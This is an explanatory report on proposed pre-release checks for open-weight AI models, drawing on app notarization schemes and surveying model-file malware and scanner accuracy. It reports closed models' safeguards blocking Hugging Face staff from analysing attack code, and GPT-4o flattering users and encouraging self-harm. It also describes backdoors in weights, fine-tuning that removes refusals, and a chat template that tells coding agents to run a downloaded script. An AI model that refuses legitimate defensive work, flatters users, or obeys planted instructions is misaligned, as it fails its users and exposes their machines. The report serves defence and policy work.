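# Pre-release safety checks for open-weight and third-party AI models

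## What is a two-tier check on AI models, and what would it apply to?

A two-tier check on AI models is a proposed way to govern models that developers publish for download. Every model on a public distribution site would have to pass a minimum check, an automated test only for a few defined dangers. Developers could also apply for an optional review, in which the distributor judges a model's quality, documentation and fit with the distributor's policies. The nearest precedent is Apple's notarization, an automated scan of Mac software distributed outside the company's App Store.

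AI models are stranger than programs, and they are distributed differently. Following one model from its developer to a laptop introduces most of the terms.

### From a developer to a laptop

The Chinese technology company Alibaba trains a family of models called Qwen. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, consists of about nine billion numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a model costs far more than copying it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without Alibaba's involvement.

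Qwen3.5-9B is an open-weight model because Alibaba publishes its weights for download. The term "open source", which people often use for such models, properly covers the training data and code as well, and developers seldom release those. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

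Alibaba puts the file on a hub, a site where people upload models for others to download. Hugging Face is the largest hub, ModelScope serves mainly Chinese users, and Civitai specialises in image generators. Other people then publish modified copies. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed a version of Qwen3.5-9B from a user called Jackrong, with about 306,000 downloads. Jackrong had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The copy's name suggests that the examples came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a rival Chinese model. A second copy, with about 706,000 downloads, came from Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models.

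Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, nine billion weights fill about 18 gigabytes; at 4 bits they fill about 4.5, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), a list of the summer's new models, includes a 27-billion-weight model compressed much further, to 3.9 gigabytes, which runs on a laptop at about 44 tokens (word fragments) a second.

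Jackrong's and Unsloth's files are both derivatives, models made by changing another model's weights. The original developer is usually not involved in making them. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest of the hub's August report, the hub held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, the usual file format for running models on personal computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them.

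Some users use models without downloading them, through cloud companies that keep catalogues of models, many from third parties, and rent them out on their own servers. *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* (PYMNTS) reports that the American start-up Reflection had more than 40 partners, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, when it launched its first open-weight model in October 2026. Hosted use has grown fast. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026) cites traffic data from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests on to various models, showing that open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens in August 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December. A catalogue's operator can withdraw a model from every customer at once, whereas a hub can only stop offering the file.

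### What the hubs hold

Hugging Face passed 2 million public models during 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026) and had more than 3 million by December 2026. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a news item on the hub's autumn report. That is about 6,600 a day, though a repository may hold a dataset or a small application instead of a model. The AI Wire reports that the number of models rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million between January and August, or roughly 2,400 a day after deletions. AI World (2025) links the faster growth since 2024 to small fine-tuned models, which let many more people contribute.

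Derivatives make up a large part of this stock, but their exact number is uncertain. The hub's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, put Qwen's derivatives at 151,448 and Google's at 82,506, with 180 to 210 new Qwen-based repositories appearing every day. In the same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. The count depends heavily on the method. In March, Hugging Face found 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Such labels are also unreliable. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important descriptive field missing or wrong.

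*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face traffic, found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with a further round of general training for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. More relevant to a safety check, 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models as family trees, with a base model at the root and children and grandchildren below it.

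Use is very uneven. About half of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads each, by Hugging Face's count in March, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. Most of the effort of checking every model would therefore go to models that hardly anyone downloads. But a check that skipped unpopular models would also skip every new upload, since each one starts with no downloads.

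The most capable open-weight models are few, very large and mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In November Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world by number of weights. The Western releases in October were Reflection's Beam and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. By Reflection's own figures, Beam scored 44.4 on DeepSWE, a programming test; 褚 compares this with 61.0 for GLM-5.3, 68.0 for Kimi K3 and 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed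 ones by four months on average.

### Why the check has to come before release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but not the copies people had already downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

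Revocation, the withdrawal of an approval after release, is correspondingly weak. It stops a hub or catalogue from offering a model to new users, but it does not remove copies from private machines, and the prospect of revocation may encourage people to make more copies. After Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, technology bloggers urged readers to save their favourite models, including compressed versions, while they still could. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* collects these warnings and mentions a modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face had removed for breaking its content policy. Repairs are also limited, because a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to download it, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone overnight.

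The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to the company's servers. It can ask customers who they are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A developer can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's computer. It can supply filters that block harmful requests, but the user can switch them off. Licence terms are little more effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

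Users can also change the model itself, and they may weaken its safeguards without meaning any harm. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. The resulting model may seem fine to the person who made it and pass standard tests.

One remedy is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps, with evaluation between steps, before publishing the weights. This can reveal problems while the developer still has control, but publishing the weights remains irreversible.

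The size of the largest open models limits some of the danger of misuse, at least for now. The largest in 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion weights, which would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. Tse and colleagues conclude that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the biggest models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes money and skill. This is reasonable, but once one such actor has stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, anyone else can download the altered copy for free.

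### What openness is good for

People want open weights for the same features that make them hard to control. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla, which reports both cases, also puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used capability index, at 60% of the price. Hospitals, banks and governments can run an open model on their own premises and keep their data there.

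Open weights help researchers because some questions can't be studied without them. Casper and colleagues, who write about the risks of open weights, cite DeepSeek's R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and let smaller countries and companies rely somewhat less on a few suppliers.

Defenders use open models as well. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked this. Staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire's digest of the company's account.

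The total value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to argue from open science and open-source software. Some sources also have an interest in openness. Mozilla campaigns for it, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, publishes the GLM models. However, that framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific assessment, for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. The evidence of harm is also uneven. Harm from sexual abuse imagery is already happening, but as of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse. They warned against reading that as proof of safety.

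Hedlin also argues that if the United States banned open-weight models, the rest of the world would keep downloading Chinese ones. A narrow minimum check is appealing partly because it would leave nearly all of this activity alone.

### Four dangers, four kinds of test

The minimum check would cover both original and derivative models, whether a company or a hobbyist uploads them. The optional review would cover bias, poor documentation and mediocre performance. Even small error rates matter at this scale. If the check wrongly flagged one harmless model in a hundred (a false positive), it would stop about 24 of the 2,400 new models each day and flag about 30,000 of the 3 million already on Hugging Face. A false negative, a harmful model that passes, is worse than the equivalent mistake in a catalogue, because nobody can recall the copies.

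What the check should look for is less obvious than it sounds, because "unsafe model" covers four different problems.

Malicious code is the most familiar risk. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded, so a download may steal passwords before the model produces any output, even if the weights themselves are sound. A scanner can check the file for such code without running the model, much as antivirus software does.

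A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained into the weights, so there is no such code to find. It appears only in the presence of a particular trigger, perhaps a phrase or a date. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many parties, sometimes in several countries, and that any of these parties can add a backdoor. To find one, the tester has to examine the model's internal workings or try a great many inputs, usually without knowing the trigger.

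A model can have a dangerous capability, such as helping someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, even if nothing is wrong with its file and it works as its developer intended. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases. Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do. A capability test therefore needs a threshold for how much help is too much. It also has to measure the worst case, which is what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it, because a few hours of fine-tuning may remove the published version's refusals.

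Some people build models for an illegal purpose. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and they also describe text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Such a model may be small, free of malicious code and unremarkable in general ability, so it could pass a file scan, a search for backdoors and a capability test. The distributor has to work out what the model was built to do from its description, its output, the uploader's other work and, where available, the training examples.

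## What have two-tier checks achieved for ordinary software?

Software companies have run checks of this kind for about a decade. Apple, Mozilla and Google each check software that people install from outside the company's store, and review software in the store more fully. For software from outside the store, Apple scans Mac programs for known malware, Mozilla runs browser extensions through an automatic validator, and Google, under a new Android rule, establishes who is behind an app but doesn't review what the app does.

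### Apple's check on Mac programs

To offer a Mac program on a website, a developer first obtains a Developer ID from Apple, a certificate for signing software. The signature ties the program to the developer's account and reveals any later alteration. The developer then uploads the signed program to Apple's notary service. According to Apple's support page *Notarization*, Apple scans the program for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket, which the developer attaches to the program. The developer can then distribute it anywhere. When Apple explained the system to developers in 2019, it stressed that they kept control of signing and distribution.

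Gatekeeper, part of the Mac's operating system, enforces Apple's requirements on the user's computer. When someone first opens a downloaded program, Gatekeeper checks that an identified developer signed it, that Apple notarized it and that nobody has changed it since. It also asks the user to approve the launch, according to Apple guidance reproduced by Omnis, a maker of development tools. The attached ticket lets these checks work offline. Users can override a refusal in the system settings.

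Apple can withdraw its approval in two ways. It can issue a revocation ticket, which identifies one program by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Apple's *Learn how Notarization scans for malware* explains that Macs regularly check for new revocation tickets in the background, and that Gatekeeper then blocks the program. Apple can also revoke the developer's certificate, which affects everything signed with it. In either case, the original ticket stays attached to the file, so revocation works only because the Mac keeps checking for updates.

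Apple distinguishes the two checks in its guidance: "Notarization is not App Review." App Review, the fuller tier, governs the App Store, and Apple's staff also judge an app's content, quality and business model. The notary service is automated, and people are involved mainly when somebody reports a malicious program and Apple decides whether to revoke it.

### The iPhone version adds human reviewers

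The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest digital platforms, required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from outside its store. Since 2024, users in the EU have been able to get them from alternative marketplaces and from some developers' websites. Apple also calls its check on these apps notarization, but it is a different procedure.

Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes iOS notarization as a baseline review for all apps, combining automated and human checks. The review covers known malware and other security threats, whether an app functions as promised, and whether it exposes users to serious fraud. According to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024), the malware scan is automatic, and a person checks that the app works as advertised. The same rules forbid apps to download executable code or to collect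 private data without the user's knowledge. *iOS Notarization's Human Review*, a blog post, reports that reviewers apply a subset of the App Review guidelines that is longer than it first appeared.

Apple then signs and encrypts the app. An iPhone will not install an app from a marketplace unless Apple has notarized it, as MacRumors' *Apple Does Deep Dive Into Security Protections and Risks* (2024) explains, and the user cannot override this. Each marketplace is also an app that needs notarization, and Apple's *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union* requires its operator to have content guidelines and moderation. Apple's summary of its DMA compliance adds that operators need measures against fraud and a way to handle refunds.

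### Mozilla signs every Firefox extension

Mozilla checks all Firefox extensions, the small programs that add features to the browser. A developer uploads the extension to Mozilla's add-ons site and chooses whether Mozilla should list it there or return a signed copy for the developer to distribute. In both cases, an automatic validator examines the code. If the code passes, Mozilla usually signs the extension before anyone has read it, though its reviewers can examine it afterwards. Listed extensions get more scrutiny, and the small group that Mozilla recommends to users must pass a security review by its staff.

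The ordinary version of Firefox blocks unsigned extensions, although the editions for developers and testers let users turn this check off. To revoke an extension, Mozilla adds it to a blocklist that every copy of Firefox downloads regularly. This disables the extension, and users can turn it back on only in less severe cases.

Mozilla's worst failure with this system came in May 2019, when it let a certificate used for signing expire. Firefox then treated nearly all extensions as unsigned and disabled them, including password managers and ad blockers, until Mozilla released a fix. The failure didn't involve malware or a misjudged extension. A mandatory check creates this risk for everything it covers, however accurate it is.

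### Android now asks who the developer is

Google's Play Protect scans Android apps from any source for malware and can warn the user, disable the app or remove it. In August 2025, Google announced that it would also require developer verification. Mint's *Google to block sideloading of apps from unverified developers on Android devices* reports that Google compared this to an identity check at an airport, because it confirms who the developer is but does not review the app's content.

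Developers must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and in some cases a government ID, according to Jacobs in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. There is also a $25 fee, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*. Developers then register each app, which Google claims takes less than ten minutes. Certified Android devices, which come with Google's services, check for the registration when an app is installed. The rule doesn't cover Chinese phones without those services or replacement versions of Android.

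Open-source developers strongly criticised the original plan, warning that it would end sideloading, the installation of apps from outside a store. In November 2025 Google promised experienced users a way round the rule, which Forsythe (2026) describes in *Android developer verification*. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits one day and then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The phone will then install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, still with a warning. Google designed the wait to frustrate telephone scammers, who keep their victims on the line and hurry them through security warnings. Developers can also install unregistered apps from a computer with a tool called ADB, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

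By late 2026 the rule was only partly in force. It took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for participating stores (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). So it did not yet cover apps that people download directly from websites, which worry Google most. The worldwide rollout is due to begin in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and to extend to every source of apps over the following months (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). UA.News gives 1 March as the expected date for full operation.

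Google says registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installations worldwide. This is limited reassurance for small developers, because a few popular apps make up so many of those installations. Pogorelec points out that the remaining 1% matters to the developers whose apps are in it. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document, but it limits them to 50 devices, up from 20 in the first version. Google has also tightened the rules for its own store, Play, where it automatically registered 99% of apps and warned developers that any left unregistered could be removed worldwide.

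### Malware that Apple approved

Objective-See, a Mac security group run by the researcher Patrick Wardle, documented the first well-known failure of notarization in August 2020. A website imitating that of a popular programming tool offered a fake Adobe Flash update, and Apple had notarized the installer even though it contained Shlayer, a very common family of Mac malware. Apple revoked its approval on a Friday, but by Sunday the site was offering new copies that Apple had also notarized. Apple's scan had missed a malicious script inside the program, according to MalwareTips' *Malware bypassed macOS Gatekeeper by abusing Apple's notarization proccess*.

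Later attackers have often left the malware out of the app submitted for scanning. CrashStealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs, arrived in July 2026 through a supposed meeting app called Werkbit. Xhaflaire (2026), in *CrashStealer*, traced the process for Jamf, which sells security software for Macs. Apple had notarized Werkbit, which contained no code for stealing data. When the victim opened it, Werkbit fetched a command from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that command downloaded a script from the attackers' server. The script then downloaded the malware, which Apple's notary service had never scanned. It put the malware in a hidden folder, replaced its signature with one made on the victim's machine, and started it.

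The attackers had registered an Apple developer account under the name Emil Grigorov, according to iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app*. Apple's account requirement did not stop them, whether or not such a person exists. Apple's *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* also warns developers about attackers who try to take over legitimate accounts or pose as consultants and ask to join a developer's team. This is evidence against expecting too much of Google's identity rule, although finding a new name and account for each attempt does take an attacker some effort.

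Apple can take weeks or years to revoke its approval of malware. Jamf first saw the CrashStealer malware in early May, but the attackers seem to have built the notarized installer only in late June, when they registered its website. Apple had revoked the credentials by 15 July, when MacRumors' *CrashStealer Malware Impersonates Apple Tool to Steal Mac Passwords and Crypto* (2026) reported the revocation, so the approval lasted less than a month. Particle.news' *Researchers Uncover Notarized macOS Backdoor and Cross-Platform RAT Using Telegram C2* reports that ChillyHell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Mac, passed notarization in 2021 and sat on a public Dropbox page until Jamf came across it in May 2025. Apple then revoked its certificates, about four years after notarizing the program.

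Even a prompt revocation may be incomplete. In December 2025 Jamf analysed a notarized version of another password stealer, MacSync. Apple revoked the developer's certificate after Jamf reported it, but Jamf's *From ClickFix to code signed* found none of the program's hashes on Apple's revocation list at the time of analysis.

Outsiders discovered the malware in all four cases. This gives some indication of who catches what the scan misses, but not of the scan's error rate. Apple does not publish how many programs its notary service refuses, how many of those are harmless, or how many approved programs it later revokes as malicious. Jamf also has a commercial interest in showing that Apple's built-in protection is insufficient, although Apple's revocations support its findings.

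### Has anyone measured fewer infections?

There is no good measurement of how many infections any of these checks has prevented. The closest substitute is Google's comparison between apps from its store and apps from elsewhere. In August 2025 Google claimed that sideloaded apps carried 50 times the risk of malware. A later Google announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *Google rolling out Android developer verification*, put the figure at "over 90 times more malware". Both figures date from before the new rule took effect, so they don't measure its effect. The two groups of apps also differ in many ways. Google reviews and scans the apps in its store as well as identifying their developers, and the reviewing and scanning may explain much more of the gap than the identification does.

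Google introduced similar identity checks on Play in 2023 and reports that fewer criminals have exploited anonymity there since, but Mint's account of the claim gives no figures. Useful evidence could become available from 2027 if Google publishes countries' infection rates before and after the rule applies to direct downloads.

Attackers' behaviour provides some indirect evidence of the checks' effect. Many attackers now persuade victims to run malicious commands themselves instead of trying to get a program past Gatekeeper. In a technique called ClickFix, a fake support page tells the user to paste a line of text into Terminal, the Mac's command window. Apple added protections against this in macOS 26.4. Help Net Security's *New macOS infostealer impersonates Apple, Microsoft, and Google* (2026) describes a data-stealing program called Reaper that avoids these protections by using a different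 Apple program, Script Editor. Reaper opens Script Editor with the malicious script already loaded and hidden below a block of filler text, so the victim only has to click "Run".

Attackers would hardly go to this trouble if notarization didn't hinder them. But MacSync moved in the opposite direction, from ClickFix to a notarized program, which suggests that attackers use whichever route is easier at the time. Notarization has probably made the simplest attacks harder, and an unknown share of the others has bypassed it.

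*Experts claim to have found more weaknesses in Apple's Gatekeeper tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that Gatekeeper also does not cover programs assembled on the Mac itself. This gap is by design. The researchers who raised it consider it a weakness, but Apple seemed untroubled. Apple's attitude is understandable, since programmers could hardly work if they had to send Apple every version they wanted to try.

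### Do narrow checks turn into policy control?

Critics of notarization argue that a company which can refuse software for safety reasons will eventually refuse it for other reasons. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study and change, contributed to a complaint about Apple's compliance with the DMA. FSFE (2025) calls mobile app notarization illegal and accuses Apple of using its control over installation to exclude free software from iPhones and iPads.

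Several of Apple's decisions support the charge. In June 2024 Apple refused to notarize UTM SE, an app that runs old PC operating systems on an iPhone. The app's developers said Apple first cited a guideline about emulators and later the ban on running downloaded code. A month later Apple accepted UTM SE into the App Store, which has a fuller review than the baseline one the app had failed. In July 2024 Apple twice rejected the marketplace app of Epic Games, a rival that was fighting it in court. Epic said Apple objected that an install button and a label for in-app purchases looked too much like its own. Apple then approved the app and asked Epic to change the button and label later.

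Once a company can disable software everywhere, governments can also require it to do so for purposes the check never had, and narrow technical criteria don't prevent this. In 2025, Apple withdrew its approval of iTorrent, a file-sharing app available through the alternative marketplace AltStore PAL, saying it had to comply with sanctions rules. Nobody had accused the app of containing malware.

The best evidence that Apple doesn't use notarization to enforce all its preferences is Hot Tub, a pornography app that reached iPhones through AltStore PAL in February 2025 after Apple notarized it. Apple publicly condemned the app, said it would never allow it in the App Store, and blamed the European Commission for forcing it to permit the distribution. Pressure from the DMA probably explains part of Apple's restraint, and a voluntary scheme for AI models would have no such law behind it.

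Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* argues that the DMA has made iPhones less safe by opening "new avenues for malware, fraud and scams, illicit and harmful content", and presents notarization as a way to reduce the danger. The DMA lets Apple take measures against apps that endanger the integrity of the device or its operating system, provided that the measures are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. In June 2024, the European Commission announced preliminary steps to investigate the checks Apple applies to apps and marketplaces from outside its store. In November 2025, the FSFE was still urging the Commission to enforce the DMA.

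The critics are right about the iPhone scheme, but the Mac scheme has given them much less to complain about. The Mac scheme is an automatic scan for known malware, which doesn't assess buttons or emulators. The iPhone disputes arose where Apple's reviewers applied broader guidelines to products that competed with Apple's. Google's identity rule involves no judgement of the app, but it lets Google exclude a developer from nearly all Android phones. Mint suggests that this power may be part of the rule's appeal to Google, since an antitrust ruling in a case brought by Epic obliges Google to open its store to rival stores.

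### What would carry over to models

All these schemes depend on a device or browser that refuses unapproved software. Open-weight models have no equivalent. A file of weights is data that many free programs can load without anyone's approval, and a competent programmer can write another such program. A hub can refuse to host a model that fails a check, but it can't block the model from running on a user's machine the way a Mac can block an app. Stronger enforcement would have to involve cloud companies, the software that runs models or hardware makers.

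This would weaken revocation most. Apple's revocation tickets work because Macs collect them and because identical copies of a program have the same hash. CrashStealer, which ran on Macs, changed its own hash by signing itself again, without altering what it did. Changing a model's hash is even easier, since compressing the weights rewrites most of the file. A list of banned hashes would therefore catch exact copies of a harmful model but miss compressed ones. Closing the uploader's account would remove their files from the hub but leave derivatives that others had posted.

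Distributors have nothing like the large collections of known examples that antivirus companies have built over decades, except when they look for malicious code in model files. Models also allow a version of CrashStealer's trick. A clean model can pass a check and then receive its harmful training on the user's computer, or from a small additional file that the user downloads elsewhere. The finished model, like a program assembled on a Mac, would never have been checked.

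Verifying uploaders' identities would be easier to copy, because it does not depend on detecting anything in the weights. It could slow down someone who repeatedly uploads harmful models under new names, and it would let a hub act against all of that person's files at once. But it would end anonymous publishing, which some hobbyists and researchers value. Google's compromise for hobbyists would also work less well for models. A hub could limit an unverified uploader to 50 downloads, but anyone who downloaded the file could pass it on, and phones would not block it from running.

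Apple's dispute with Epic suggests a further precaution. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, publishes its own open-weight models and would be deciding whether its competitors' models could appear on the largest hub. A minimum check would be easier to trust if Nvidia followed a short public list of defined dangers, gave a reason for each refusal, and allowed appeals to someone outside the company.

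## Can a scanner find malicious code in a model file?

The best scanners find most of the malicious code in model files, but on a public hub they flag many more harmless models than malicious ones. Hugging Face already scans every upload, so researchers have measured this danger in more detail than most other dangers a minimum check might cover. Restricting the file formats a hub accepts would remove much of the problem before any scanner runs.

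### How loading a model can run code

A program saves a model by turning the objects in its memory into a file, which another program can load to rebuild them. Most AI developers work in Python, whose built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file contains numbers and also instructions, such as to create a list, or to fetch a function and call it with certain values. Python carries out these instructions in order until it has rebuilt the model.

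Pickle can store almost any object, but a pickle file can also call any function that Python can reach, including one that sends commands to the operating system. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file in March 2025. About 21% offered the model only in pickle format. The developers of the best-known language models have mostly moved to safer formats, but some people who fine-tune those models add a pickle file that records their training settings. A fine-tuned model can therefore bring back a risk that the original developer had removed.

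Malicious code can also be outside the pickle file, because a repository usually holds more than weights. Some models with unusual designs need their own Python files, which a common loading library will run if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". Other repositories include scripts that are supposed to install the model. In May 2026, the repository for a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, had instructions to run such a script, which downloaded a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository topped the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number.

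Attackers can also use a less obvious route, the chat template, which is a small program that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects and can add text that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two accounts that exploited this. When a certain phrase appeared, one account's templates inserted an instruction for any coding agent using the model to download and run a script. The other account, Mir2k, hid a remote-control program for Windows computers inside two GGUF files. Days later it changed the templates so that the models prompted users to run a command that would unpack the program.

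### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and a header that describes how to read them. It has no instructions for Python to carry out, so loading it does not run code from the file. Hugging Face says outside experts, including the security company Trail of Bits, have audited the format. Düzgün points out that the loader also rejects any file with extra data in it. This prevents someone from hiding data the way Mir2k did in GGUF files.

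The safetensors format doesn't secure the rest of the repository, which has a chat template in a separate file and can include custom Python code. In November 2026 JFrog, which sells security tools for software developers, found an account publishing fake models built by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. The first fake model included malicious pickle files. Five hours later the account published another with no weights, only code for stealing passwords and keys, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

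Safetensors also protects only those who use it. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that held both. The format does not protect against backdoors.

### How scanners decide

The simplest model scanners use a blocklist. Picklescan, which Hugging Face helped develop, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and flags any that call a function on its list of dangerous functions. ModelScan does the same for a wider range of formats. These tools are fast, but someone has to keep the list up to date. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan missed. A blocklist can also cause false alarms, because the same function may be harmless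 in one model and dangerous in another.

An allowlist permits only approved functions. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has loaded pickle files this way by default since version 2.6. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that adds the same protection with one line of code. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each library by analysing that library's source code. Allowlists usually run on the user's computer when the model loads, so they are the closest equivalent models have to the Mac's Gatekeeper, but they are easier to avoid. The developers of flair, a popular language-processing library, turned off PyTorch's protection because it blocked their own models.

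Antivirus programs compare files with signatures of known malware. Hugging Face uses the free scanner ClamAV, and Cisco, which maintains it, has added detection for threats specific to AI models. Signatures work poorly against malware that keeps changing. In early 2026, attackers used Hugging Face to host Android malware and uploaded a slightly different version about every 15 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*. They had made more than 6,000 changes to their repository in 29 days.

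A fourth kind of scanner runs the model and checks what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents one called ModelShield. It loads a model in a monitored environment, gives it a made-up input and records each request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. It then compares sequences of requests with 195 attack patterns. Reading a file of passwords doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, but reading it and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address does.

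Running untrusted models is risky for the hub. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that was processing it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026). A hub that tested every upload by running it would need to isolate the machines it used from its other systems.

### What happens after a flag

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file whenever a repository changes. The hub shows results from outside companies' scanners alongside those from ClamAV and Picklescan. The *Third-party scanner* pages cover two of these companies' scanners: Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other files, and JFrog's scanner, which is meant to determine whether any code it finds is harmful. Hugging Face explains that code inside model files is not always malicious.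 Since October 2025, the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs.

Scanning is mandatory. If a scan marks a file as unsafe, the hub displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file, but the documentation doesn't mention blocking downloads. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* explains that a company can block flagged models for its own staff by routing downloads through a server that rejects them (Cloudsmith sells such a service). Hugging Face disables repositories once it has confirmed that they are malicious, often after an outside report.

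The way the hub combines its scanners' results can produce both false alarms and false assurances. It displays the most severe label that any scanner gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The hub labeled the study's harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, which lets developers include their own code. It labeled the study's malicious models in another format, Skops, "Safe" although none of the scanners could read Skops files. A label such as "not scanned" would easily fix the second error, which matters more because a false assurance is worse for users than no label.

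### How often the scanners are wrong

The most useful test set comes from Kellas and colleagues, who collected 252 harmless pickle models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same files. The table combines both sets of results.

| Tool | How it decides | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) | Malicious models missed (of 84) |
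|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Blocklist | 16 (6.3%) | 5 (6.0%) |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelAudit | Blocklist and known flaws | 91 (36.1%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
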